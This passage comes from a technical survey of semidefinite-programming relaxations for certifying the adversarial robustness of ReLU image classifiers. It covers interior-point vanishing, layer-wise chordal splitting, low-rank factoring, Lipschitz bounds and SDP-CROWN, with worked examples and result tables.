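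*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) addresses the condition that the relaxation drops. In a real run of the network, P[x²] = P[x]² for every activation and every combination of activations. The positive semidefinite condition enforces only P[x²] ≥ P[x]². The reverse inequality, P[x²] ≤ P[x]², is not convex, so a semidefinite program cannot include it directly. Ma and Sojoudi approximate it by disjunctive programming, which splits a range into cases and derives constraints that hold in all of them.

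In the two-neuron example, x₂ lies either between 0 and 1, where x₂² ≤ x₂, or between −1 and 0, where x₂² ≤ −x₂. Both limits are tighter than the original x₂² ≤ 1. Solving each case separately gives a bound of about 2.19. More cuts reduce the gap further, and Ma and Sojoudi aim to shrink it to zero. But each round requires solving the semidefinite program again, which is a serious obstacle when one solution takes hours.

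*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from an exact convex formulation. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms vvᵀ in which no entry of v is negative. Shifting the inputs and introducing s = z − a for each neuron makes all the variables non-negative, and the ReLU conditions become z ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and zs = 0. If the matrix of products of these variables must be completely positive and satisfy the network's linear equations, the only feasible matrices are averages over real runs of the network, so the optimum is φ\*.

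This formulation does not make the problem easier, because even deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, but it shows what each relaxation leaves out. The 2018 relaxation keeps the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. A completely positive matrix also has no negative entries, and in these variables the products of Lan and colleagues impose exactly that condition. The −0.29 in the two-neuron example violates it, so no average over real runs could produce that entry. Adding this condition is still not always enough, because for matrices with five or more rows, some are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries but are not completely positive.

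### Deep networks and the vanishing interior

Adding constraints can also make the program harder to solve. Interior-point solvers move through strictly feasible matrices, which satisfy the constraints and have only positive eigenvalues. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* reports that such matrices become scarce as networks get deeper, a problem it calls interior-point vanishing.

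Strict feasibility was tested by computing the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of an allowed matrix can take. The program is strictly feasible if this value is positive. The tests used networks with 20 neurons per layer, images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels and a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. On MNIST, the value averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two layers, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for four, 8 × 10⁻⁸ for six and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for eight. At ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems, and the average was slightly negative, which can only be numerical error. At 16 layers, it finished none. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

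The steady decline suggests that the interior shrinks with depth rather than disappearing suddenly at ten layers, though the difference hardly matters for a solver with limited precision.

The paper offers two explanations, neither of which fully accounts for the effect of depth. The first concerns neurons that are always off. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, the constraints force P[z²] = 0, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only positive eigenvalues. But the experiments removed neurons with a zero upper bound beforehand, and the argument does not apply to neurons that are always off but have a positive upper bound. The second is a theorem that limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most (1 + T)‖w‖², where w contains a neuron's weights and bias. A single neuron with a very small w is enough to make this limit tiny, but T normally grows from layer to layer, so the limit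 for a given w gets weaker with depth.

Neurons that are always on may also contribute. Averaging vvᵀ over many real runs gives an allowed matrix, and all its eigenvalues are positive unless some fixed combination of the activations is zero for every allowed input. An always-on neuron creates such a combination, because its output minus its input is always zero. Replacing these neurons with their linear expressions might restore some of the allowed set's interior.

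The authors then tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images with an ordinary double-precision solver, counting a problem as solved if the primal and dual values agreed to within 10⁻⁶. Two helped substantially. ε-SDP allows the ReLU equation z(z − a) = 0 to be off by 0.01, and B-Remove drops the activation bounds on all layers except the input. Both enlarge the set of allowed matrices, so the method stays sound. The table gives the percentage of 50 problems solved at each depth.

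| Layers | 2018 relaxation | ε-SDP | B-Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 78 | 100 |
| 16 | 0 | 24 | 66 |

Rescaling the matrix, rescaling the network's weights, and replacing the ReLU with a slightly leaky version each solved at most 8% of the ten-layer problems and none of the deeper ones.

ε-SDP loosened the bound noticeably, while B-Remove had little effect on it. From this, *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem* concludes that activation bounds on the hidden layers are a habit inherited from linear methods and do more harm than good. That conclusion is too broad, because the 2018 relaxation certified few images without these bounds, and tighter ones helped on MLP-Adv. The 2025 comparison covers only problems that every method solved, which excludes most of the deep ones, on networks with 20 neurons per layer. It also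 measures the change in the bound, not the number of images certified.

According to the paper, first-order methods are likely to suffer even more than interior-point solvers. SDP-FO may converge more slowly, but its certificates remain valid. The primal and dual optimal values are still equal, because strict feasibility of the dual is enough to guarantee this. However, if the primal has no interior, optimal multipliers may not exist, and some multipliers may grow without limit as the dual value approaches the optimum. A subgradient method with a fixed number of steps would then stop short of the optimum, leaving an optimisation gap.

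Nobody seems to have tested this on SDP-FO, which was evaluated on classifiers with at most three hidden layers. B-Remove would not be a simple fix for SDP-FO, because SDP-FO's eigenvalue shift requires a known bound on every activation.

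## Saving memory by splitting or factoring the matrix

SDP-FO saves memory by searching only for multipliers, so it never stores P, the matrix of products of activations. Other methods search for P itself. Some store only the entries that appear in the constraints, while others write P as VVᵀ and store V, which has only a few columns. Accurate general-purpose solvers can then handle the smaller problems in far fewer steps than SDP-FO's subgradient search needs.

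### Splitting the matrix between layers

Each layer of a feedforward network receives only the outputs of the layer before it, so no constraint contains a product of activations from layers that are further apart. Take a network with one neuron per layer: an input x between −1 and 1, y = ReLU(x) and z = ReLU(y − ½). Its matrix is

```
1    x    y    z
x    x²   xy   ·
y    xy   y²   yz
z    ·    yz   z²
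```

The dots mark the product xz. No constraint uses it, but the solver still has to find a value for it that keeps the whole matrix positive semidefinite. Chordal decomposition drops this entry and instead requires two smaller matrices to be positive semidefinite, one with rows for 1, x and y and the other with rows for 1, y and z. The entries for y and y² appear in both matrices and must have the same values in each.

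The split leaves the relaxation's optimum unchanged. If the full matrix is positive semidefinite, so are the two smaller ones. Conversely, if the smaller ones are positive semidefinite and agree, some value of the missing entry makes the full matrix positive semidefinite too. One such value gives x and z the covariance

cov(x, z) = cov(x, y) · cov(y, z) / var(y),

which is what they would have if y accounted for the whole connection between them. (If var(y) is zero, a covariance of zero works.) For example, average the runs from x = −1 and x = 1, which give (y, z) = (0, 0) and (1, ½). Then cov(x, y) = 0.5, cov(y, z) = 0.125 and var(y) = 0.25. The formula gives 0.25, which is the true covariance of x and z over the two runs.

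A split can be represented as a graph with a point for each activation and a line between any two activations whose product the split keeps. The split is exact if this graph is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours on the loop. A ring of four points is not chordal, and a split with this graph can allow impossible covariances. For example, suppose four random numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, with covariance 1 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth, but −1 between the fourth and first. Each of these covariances is possible by itself, but all four together are not, because the first three force the numbers to be equal. A feedforward network avoids this problem if the split keeps every product within each pair of neighbouring layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past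 the next layer, would need larger blocks.

Splitting saves the most memory for deep, narrow networks. For MLP-Adv, the blocks still hold about 543,000 of P's 645,000 distinct entries, because most of the entries belong to the inputs and the first hidden layer. With nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, splitting reduces the number of distinct entries from 3.3 million to 1.1 million. For the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A, the first block alone would have at least 6,673 rows, compared with about 10,000 for the whole matrix.

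The matrix diag(κ) − M(λ) in SDP-FO's certificates has zeros in the same places, since it also involves only products between neighbouring layers. A checker could therefore run the Cholesky factorisation one layer at a time, holding at most about two layers' rows in memory. This would avoid much of the N² memory the final check needs for deep networks, though not for CNN-A.

### Layer-based solvers

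In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (2021), Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues split the 2018 relaxation in this way and added the upper side of the LP triangle for each neuron. The added constraint forces every always-off neuron to output zero, so they can delete its row. The resulting relaxation, LayerSDP, has the same optimum as a single large matrix with the same constraints, so its bound is never looser than that of the 2018 relaxation or the LP relaxation. The interior-point solver MOSEK computes the bound and returns multipliers, which anyone could check after an eigenvalue shift.

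Requiring the blocks to agree adds an equation for every entry they share. Two blocks that share a layer of 200 neurons have about 20,300 entries in common, and an interior-point solver needs an unknown for each equation. Batten and colleagues reduce the number of equations by merging some neighbouring blocks, but this makes the blocks larger.

They also tried FastSDP, a version that needs less computation, in which the blocks must have the same values for the activations they share but can have different values for the products of those activations. It is still sound, but it loses information about how neurons vary together. At the optimum of the two-neuron example, z₁ tends to rise when z₂ falls. In FastSDP, they could rise together in the next block, which would make the computed range too wide for a later neuron that receives z₁ + z₂.

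They tested the methods on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent, with the average solving time per image in brackets. The names of the last four networks give the number of layers and the number of neurons in each layer. The last column gives only the time for the 2018 relaxation, measured on three images.

| Network | PGD limit | LP | FastSDP | LayerSDP | SDP-FO | 2018 relaxation |
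|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 94 | 65 | 72 (81 s) | 91 (160 s) | 84 (811 s) | 3,974 s |
| 6 × 100 | 91 | 21 | 24 (31 s) | 75 (545 s) | 0 | 2,456 s |
| 9 × 100 | 86 | 18 | 18 (39 s) | 35 (470 s) | 0 | 2,386 s |
| 6 × 200 | 96 | 30 | 33 (89 s) | 92 (2,133 s) | 0 | 16,030 s |
| 9 × 200 | 91 | 27 | 27 (131 s) | 42 (1,874 s) | 0 | 19,698 s |

On the four deeper networks, FastSDP verifies at most three more images than the LP relaxation, while LayerSDP verifies up to 62 more. Nearly all of the semidefinite relaxation's advantage on these networks therefore comes from carrying covariances from one block to the next.

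SDP-FO verified nothing on the deeper networks within its iteration limit. Batten and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings, and their run on MLP-Adv verified 84% of the images, while Dathathri and colleagues report 91.0%. Better settings might therefore have helped on the deeper networks, but the failure there also fits the concern that deep networks make the relaxation harder for first-order methods to solve.

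Some of the speed-up over the 2018 relaxation does not come from splitting. A network with one hidden layer has only one block, so there is nothing to split, yet LayerSDP took 12 seconds instead of 2,453 on the LP-trained network from the 2018 experiment. Deleting always-off neurons probably explains most of this speed-up, since few neurons in that network switch. On the network trained with the gradient bound, where many more neurons switch, the time fell only from 17,726 seconds to 3,392.

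The triangle constraint mattered in a test on a smaller network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and no adversarial training. At radii of 0.03 to 0.04, the 2018 relaxation verified fewer images than the LP relaxation. Its looseness on single neurons can therefore outweigh the benefit of treating neurons jointly. LayerSDP avoids this because it contains both relaxations.

Lan and colleagues added their product constraints to a layered relaxation of this kind. On MNIST networks with about 1,000 neurons, the share of images certified rose from 35% to 70%. The 35% is probably LayerSDP's result on the 9 × 100 network. On networks with about 10,000 neurons, as large as the convolutional networks that SDP-FO handled, the share rose from 0% to 82%.

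Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) applied chordal decomposition to DeepSDP in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, splitting its matrix into small blocks. DeepSDP can couple pairs of neurons, and each pair in distant layers adds a product that the small blocks do not contain, so the split is exact only if those pairs are left out. Fazlyab and colleagues found that coupling neurons in different layers tightened the bound, so leaving those pairs out loosens it even when the split is exact.

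### One problem for all classes

All these methods solve a separate problem for each wrong class. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, certifying one image takes up to 99 semidefinite programs. In July 2026, Boyer and colleagues combined them into one. They give each wrong class j a variable βⱼ that is 1 if the attack targets that class and 0 otherwise, require the βⱼ to add up to 1, and maximise

Σ βⱼ · (score of class j) − (score of the true class).

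The maximum is the largest of the separate maxima for the wrong classes, so a negative upper bound on it certifies the image against all of them. The products of βⱼ with the last layers' activations become extra entries in the final block of the split matrix.

This reformulation is exact, but its relaxation may not be, because the relaxed βⱼ can take values between 0 and 1, which lets the solver spread an attack over several classes. With the same constraints on the network, the combined bound cannot be tighter than the worst of the separate bounds, because any solution for one class is also a solution of the combined problem. Boyer and colleagues therefore add inequalities for the new variables, one of which requires the chosen class to have the highest score among the wrong classes. Solving one problem instead of many also leaves time for more of the product constraints that Lan and colleagues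 introduced.

They also delete neurons that are always on, which shrinks the blocks further. Such a neuron is a linear function of the previous layer, so they can substitute that function wherever the neuron appears in the program. But the substitution creates products between non-adjacent layers, which the blocks do not contain. They replace each missing product with linear inequalities based on the ranges of its two factors. This loosens the bound, but solving the combined problem took over 60% less time when always-on neurons outnumbered switching ones by more than 1.5 to 1.

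They compared three methods on fully connected, adversarially trained networks, which they retrained to match earlier descriptions. For MNIST they used 100 training images. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network | Combined | Separate, with 10% of the product constraints | Separate, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
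| MNIST 9 × 100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | one image: 92,776 s | one image: 72,136 s |

With ten classes, the combined problem is slower than LayerSDP, the method in the last column. It also certifies fewer images on the smaller MNIST network, probably because of the deleted neurons. On the larger network it certifies 15 more, with 60% of the product constraints included. Including 10% of them in the separate problems certified no extra images on either network, a much weaker effect than Lan and colleagues reported.

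The combined method is much faster on CIFAR-100, taking 35 minutes per image, while LayerSDP took 20 hours for one. Boyer and colleagues say the separate methods' time grows exponentially with the number of classes, but the number of problems grows only linearly. The CIFAR-100 network is also a poor classifier, right on only 139 of 1,000 images, and the radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one colour step. In another test, on up to 67 classes of handwritten characters and clothing, solving the combined problem took roughly the same time regardless of the number of classes.

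### Factoring the matrix

Any positive semidefinite matrix can be written as VVᵀ, and the rows of V are the vectors from the geometric picture of the relaxation. Burer and Monteiro proposed giving V only r columns, which confines the vectors to r dimensions. The solver then stores (N + 1)r numbers for its solution instead of about N²/2. With N = 10,000 and r = 10, V takes 0.8 megabytes, compared with 0.4 gigabytes for half of P. The solver doesn't need to enforce the semidefinite condition, because VVᵀ always satisfies it.

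With one column (r = 1), every vector lies on the line through **e** and the problem is the original verification problem, while r = N + 1 gives the full relaxation. The maximum never falls as r increases, because each extra column adds a dimension in which the vectors can lie. In the two-neuron example with ε = 1, the maximum is 2 for r = 1. It reaches the full relaxation's value of 1 + √2 at r = 2, because the optimal vectors all lie in the plane of **e** and **f**.

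The constraints are now quadratic in V, so the problem is no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local maximum below the global one, so the value at V is not a certificate.

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, get a valid bound from the Lagrangian dual, which is the same convex problem for every r. Their general-purpose non-convex solver, Knitro, returns multipliers along with V. They replace any negative multipliers for inequalities with zero and apply an eigenvalue shift like SDP-FO's, with a limit R² on the trace of P in place of N + 1. The resulting bound is valid however poor V is, provided that R² is at least the trace of P for every run of the network. A checker can compute such an R² from the activation bounds.

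The two-neuron example shows how a good V leads to good multipliers. At a maximum, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to **z**₁ must be zero. With weight w on the quadratic ReLU constraint, this means

**e** = w(2**z**₁ − **a**₁).

At the optimum, **z**₁ = 1.21**e** + 0.5**f** and **a**₁ = **e** + **f**, so 2**z**₁ − **a**₁ = √2 **e** and w = 1/√2. This is the weight that gave the best dual bound, 1 + √2.

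If the shifted bound is still too far from the value at V, Chiu and Zhang add a column to V, move a short way along the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue, and run the solver again. In the example, suppose the solver starts with r = 1 and stops at the true maximum, where x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and both outputs are 1. With the added column, **x**₂ can become t**f**, and the objective rises from 2 to 1 + √(1 + t²), reaching the relaxation's optimum at t = 1.

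The value has to rise above 2, the true maximum, because this dual cannot prove an upper bound that low. Chiu and Zhang describe their low-rank relaxation as at least as tight as the full one, which is true of its maximum but not of the bound they can certify. Factoring reduces the memory needed to reach the full relaxation's optimum, but since all ranks share one dual, the certified bound can never be lower than that optimum.

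In their experiments, at most ten columns brought the gap between the value at V and the dual bound down to about 10⁻⁸. The theory guarantees this only for r of order √N, and counterexamples exist just below that threshold. The theory also assumes the solver does not get stuck at the corner of the ReLU, where a neuron's input is exactly zero. If these conditions fail, the bound may be loose.

### Results for low-rank factors

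Chiu and Zhang tested their method on a laptop with three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table shows how many of 1,000 images each method certified for the adversarially trained network and the ordinarily trained one, with the average time per image in brackets. The LP baseline computed the tightest activation bounds that linear programming allows, and one version of the low-rank method used the same bounds. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds.

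| Network and radius | PGD limit | Low rank, with activation bounds | Low rank, without | α,β-CROWN | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 |
| Ordinary, ℓ2, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 0.10 | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 760 (124 s) | 791 (2 s) | 314 |
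| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 0.15 | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 366 (125 s) | 535 (22 s) | 11 |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞, 0.05 | 401 | 267 (229 s) | 127 (154 s) | 238 (43 s) | 10 |

For ℓ2 balls, the low-rank method clearly beats branch and bound. At a radius of 1.0, it leaves only 12 images undecided on the adversarially trained network, which supports the paper's claim to have almost closed the gap, though the claim is less convincing at larger radii. For ℓ∞ balls, α,β-CROWN certifies as many images on this network as the low-rank method at radius 0.10 and more at 0.15, in much less time.

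The adversarially trained network appears to be MLP-Adv-B, on which SDP-FO verified 79.2% of 500 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10. The low-rank method verified 79.1% of 1,000 images. Two good solvers for nearly the same relaxation should agree this closely. SDP-FO took up to 15 minutes per specification on a GPU, while the low-rank method averaged under 90 seconds per image.

Chiu and Zhang also compared average bounds on adversarially trained networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons. Without activation bounds, the low-rank bound became loose at six layers and looser than the LP bound at nine, but adding them kept it well below the LP bound at every depth. The nine-layer network, with about 1,700 activations, is the largest they tested. Nobody seems to have used the method on a convolutional network the size of CNN-A. Knitro would need much more memory than storing V alone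 requires, because it also works with the derivatives of the constraints.

### Factoring the doubly non-negative relaxation

The low-rank method cannot do better than the relaxation it solves, so one way to improve it is to factor a tighter relaxation. *(DNN)²*, from August 2026, does this for the doubly non-negative relaxation, which replaces complete positivity with the weaker requirement that P is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. It uses a V with two columns and solves the problem with Knitro.

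The extra conditions make certification harder because they allow many sets of multipliers to fit the same solution. In the problem Chiu and Zhang solve, the multipliers at a solution are unique unless a neuron is at the corner of the ReLU. Here, the set Knitro returns may fail to prove that the solution is optimal even if it is. The method therefore searches all the sets that fit and picks the one whose certificate matrix has the highest minimum eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is not negative, the solution is optimal for the relaxation and its value is a valid bound.

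This search is a full-size semidefinite program, which MOSEK solves with an interior-point method, so finding the certificate requires the memory that factoring had saved. The paper leaves a scalable search to future work and notes that such a search could stop early, since any suitable multipliers are enough. But every pair of variables has a non-negativity condition, so even storing all the multipliers takes memory of order N².

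The tests used very small networks with random weights and two inputs. On 100 networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the bound matched the exact maximum in 95% of cases, and the certificate search correctly identified those cases. Across wider and deeper networks, the method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases, while the 2018 relaxation became looser as the networks grew.

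A separate timing test used networks with k hidden layers of k neurons, all weights equal to 1 and a single allowed input. MOSEK ran out of memory solving the unfactored relaxation at k = 11 (143 neurons). The factored version took longer on the smallest networks, but its running time grew much more slowly with network size. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on trained networks of useful size.

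### One bound for every input

The methods so far solve at least one semidefinite program per image. A Lipschitz constant needs only one for the whole network. It is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, where f gives the class scores and the lengths are Euclidean. The difference between two class scores then changes by at most √2 · L · ε when the input moves a distance ε. An image is robust at radius ε if the correct class leads by more than that, which takes one run of the network to check.

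Several of the people behind DeepSDP developed LipSDP, which computes an upper bound on L. It compares two runs of the network. If a neuron's input changes by Δa between them and its output by Δz, the slope inequality from DeepSDP gives Δz(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each neuron a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of the changes, whether or not a real network could produce them. The sum is never negative for two real runs, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² and L is at most √ρ. The weights tᵢ and ρ form the certificate, and checking it means testing whether one matrix has a positive eigenvalue.

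*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits this matrix between layers. The paper proves that its version, Chordal-LipSDP, gives the same bound as LipSDP with the same constraints. Xue and colleagues tested both methods on 50 random networks with two inputs, two outputs, widths of 10 to 50 and up to 50 layers. For the largest network, the split replaces a single matrix of 2,452 rows with 49 blocks of at most 100 rows each. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster on networks with more than about 20 layers.

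Xue and colleagues also coupled nearby neurons in some experiments, as the original LipSDP paper had proposed. They later added a note that this coupling is invalid, because someone had found a counterexample, so only the uncoupled version of LipSDP gives a certificate. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but only the first output changes, so the input changes differ by 0 and the output changes differ by 1. The coupled inequality subtracts the second difference from the first, multiplies the result by the second, and requires the product to be non-negative, but here it is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. DeepSDP's coupling does not have this problem because it compares two neurons within a single run.

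*On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem, much as SDP-FO does for a single image. A simple version scales the changes so that ‖Δx‖ = 1 and uses the norms of the weight matrices to find an upper limit r on the sum of the squares of all the changes in the network. If μ is the largest eigenvalue of LipSDP's matrix, then L² is at most ρ + r · max(0, μ) for any non-negative weights. A first-order method can minimise this bound using only matrix-vector products. Wang and colleagues applied their method to networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and are far too large for ordinary LipSDP.

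A Lipschitz bound covers every input, so it does not depend on which neurons are on or off near a particular one. In the two-neuron network, the smallest possible L for the output z₁ + z₂ is 2. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 1 reaches a distance of √2 from its centre, so around the input (0, 0) the Lipschitz bound on the output is 2√2, or about 2.83. This is better than the LP relaxation's 3 but worse than the semidefinite relaxation's 2.41. The Lipschitz bound is still 2.83 around (−3, 0), although both neurons are off throughout that ball and even interval arithmetic can prove that the output is always 0.

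For CIFAR-10 images, converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 multiplies the radius by about 55. Lipschitz certificates therefore work best for ℓ2 balls and for networks trained to have a small L.

For very large networks, LipSDP's weights can also come from a formula instead of a semidefinite solver. With one hidden layer, setting every tᵢ to the squared norm of the second weight matrix gives a bound on L no larger than the product of the two matrices' norms, the simplest Lipschitz bound in use. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive better formulas for networks of any depth. Any non-negative weights that satisfy LipSDP's condition give a valid certificate, but the bounds from these formulas cannot be lower than LipSDP's optimum.

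## Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

The methods described so far build one semidefinite program for the whole network. SDP-CROWN (2025) builds one for a single layer, solves it analytically and inserts the resulting formula into CROWN. It doesn't run a semidefinite solver, so it needs about as much memory as ordinary bound propagation. It is designed for ℓ2 balls, where bound propagation is weakest. Researchers also commonly use ℓ2 balls for the hidden variables of generative networks.

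### Why bound propagation is loose on a ball

CROWN maximizes linear functions over the ball exactly. For a ball with centre x̂ and radius ε, the maximum of g·x is g·x̂ + ε‖g‖, and CROWN uses this formula both for each neuron's range and for the final bound. Its bounds become loose when it replaces the ReLUs with lines. Each line must bound the ReLU over its neuron's whole range, so the lines together are valid for every combination of values in those ranges. These combinations form a box, and many of them cannot occur.

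In n dimensions, the smallest box around a ball of radius ρ has corners at distance √n · ρ from the centre. *SDP-CROWN* points out that replacing the ball with this box can therefore multiply the attacker's radius by up to √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

In the earlier two-neuron network, the neurons receive a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. If (x₁, x₂) instead ranges over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around zero, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, at the input (1, 0). Each neuron's input ranges from −√2 to √2, so CROWN uses the lines z ≤ (a + √2)/2. Their sum is x₁ + √2, which reaches about 2.41. The lines allow for both neurons receiving √2 at once, which cannot happen because a₁² + a₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) is at most 2.

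### One layer solved by hand

CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer it has a vector c of coefficients on the neurons' outputs, and it needs a vector g of slopes and an offset h such that

cᵀReLU(a) ≥ gᵀa + h

for every vector a of inputs that the neurons can receive. (This is a lower bound because the method bounds the correct class's lead, which is −φ. A positive lower bound on the lead is a certificate.)

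Suppose the vector of neuron inputs a lies in a ball with centre â and radius ρ. For fixed slopes g, the best offset is the minimum of cᵀReLU(a) − gᵀa over that ball. SDP-CROWN writes each neuron's input as u − v, where u and v are non-negative and uv = 0, so u is the neuron's output. The semidefinite relaxation then has one 3 × 3 matrix per neuron, with rows for 1, u and v. Only the ball constraint connects the neurons.

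Giving that constraint the weight λ/2 separates the problem into one small problem per neuron, which is to minimise

(c − g − λâ)u + (g + λâ)v + ½λ(u² + v²).

Since u or v must be zero, this is a parabola in one variable. Its minimum is −m²/(2λ), where m is the smallest of c − g − λâ, g + λâ and 0. The relaxed 3 × 3 problem can also average the two cases, but an average is never lower than the smaller of the two values. Adding up the neurons' minima and the constant terms gives Theorem 4.1 of the paper. For any slopes g and any λ > 0, and for every a in the ball,

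cᵀReLU(a) ≥ gᵀa + h(g, λ),

h(g, λ) = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖â‖²) + ‖m‖²/λ],

mᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λâᵢ, gᵢ + λâᵢ, 0}.

To bound z₁ + z₂ from above in the two-neuron network, set c = (−1, −1). CROWN's slopes are g = (−½, −½), the centre is zero and ρ² = 2. Then m = (−½, −½), and the offset is

h = −(λ + 1/(4λ)).

The best choice, λ = ½, gives h = −1. Reversing the signs gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. The right side is at most 2, which is the true maximum of the sum. CROWN's offset for the same slopes is −√2. Choosing λ = 1 still gives a valid bound on the sum, but a looser one of 2.25.

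When the ball's centre is zero, the best λ gives an offset of −ρ‖m‖, where ‖m‖ is the Euclidean length of m. The paper proves that no better offset exists for the same slopes in this case, but has no such guarantee for other centres. CROWN's offset is −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of m. This sum equals ‖m‖ if only one entry is non-zero, and √n‖m‖ if all the entries are equal. The offset can therefore shrink by a factor of at most √n, but the whole bound may improve by less. In the example, it fell only from 2.41 to 2.

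### The backward pass

To verify a deep network, SDP-CROWN runs CROWN's backward pass, keeps its slopes and replaces its offset at each layer with h(g, λ). It needs only one extra number λ per layer. The program improves the λs with 300 gradient steps, together with the slopes of the lower lines, which α-CROWN already optimises. (A line z ≥ αa is valid for any α between 0 and 1.)

Each layer also needs a ball that contains its inputs. The centre is what the neurons receive when the network processes the clean image. The radius is the input radius multiplied by the norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. (The formula for the centre in the paper leaves out the ReLUs. Taken literally, it could give a ball that misses the real activations.)

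An example from the paper, with the signs reversed, has two hidden layers and an input within a distance of 1 from (1, 1). The first layer computes y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂), the second computes ReLU(y₁ − y₂) and ReLU(y₂ − y₁), and the output is their sum, |y₁ − y₂|. Interval arithmetic puts both differences between −2 and 2, so the upper lines for the two second-layer ReLUs add up to 2. SDP-CROWN uses the second weight matrix's norm, which is 2, to place the differences in a ball of radius 2 around zero, and this gives an offset of size √2 for that layer. The slopes cancel when the pass moves back to the first layer, so that layer adds nothing and the final bound is √2, which is the true maximum.

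The resulting certificate does not depend on the solver. Anyone who has the slopes and the λs can check it by repeating one backward pass, without computing eigenvalues of a matrix for the whole network. The check also requires reliable upper bounds on the norms of the weight matrices, such as those from Gram iteration.

### Results on networks with a small Lipschitz constant

*SDP-CROWN* reports verified accuracy on the first 200 test images for nine networks. The table shows three of them, with accuracy in per cent and the average time per image in brackets. The method in the last column multiplies the norms of the weight matrices to get a Lipschitz constant for the network, which takes about a second or less in total.

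| Network and ℓ2 radius | PGD limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 38 (198 s) | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 (16 s) | 0 (9 s) | 3 (302 s) | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 2.5 (47 s) | 6 (282 s) | 47.5 |

ConvLarge has 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons, over six times as many neurons as CNN-A. A dense matrix over all its activations would take 34 gigabytes. SDP-CROWN verifies 63.5% of the images on this network, while α-CROWN verifies 2.5%. Branch and bound hardly helps, because too many neurons can switch between active and inactive for the search to make much progress in five minutes.

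Even the plain Lipschitz bound, one of the crudest methods available, verifies 47.5% on ConvLarge. It does well because Chiu and the other developers of SDP-CROWN retrained all nine networks to have a small Lipschitz constant. They first trained each network normally, then trained a new copy from scratch to imitate the first one's outputs while keeping the norms of its weight matrices small. Small norms also keep SDP-CROWN's balls small, so these networks are not verification-agnostic. The second stage of training also seems to reduce accuracy. The MNIST MLP classifies only 79% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 93% to 98% for the fully connected MNIST networks that SDP-FO certified.

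The paper describes SDP-CROWN as nearly as tight as full semidefinite methods, but the comparison was possible on only one network, the MNIST MLP, and the claim fails there. The low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang verified 53% of the images, taking about 18 minutes per image, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%.

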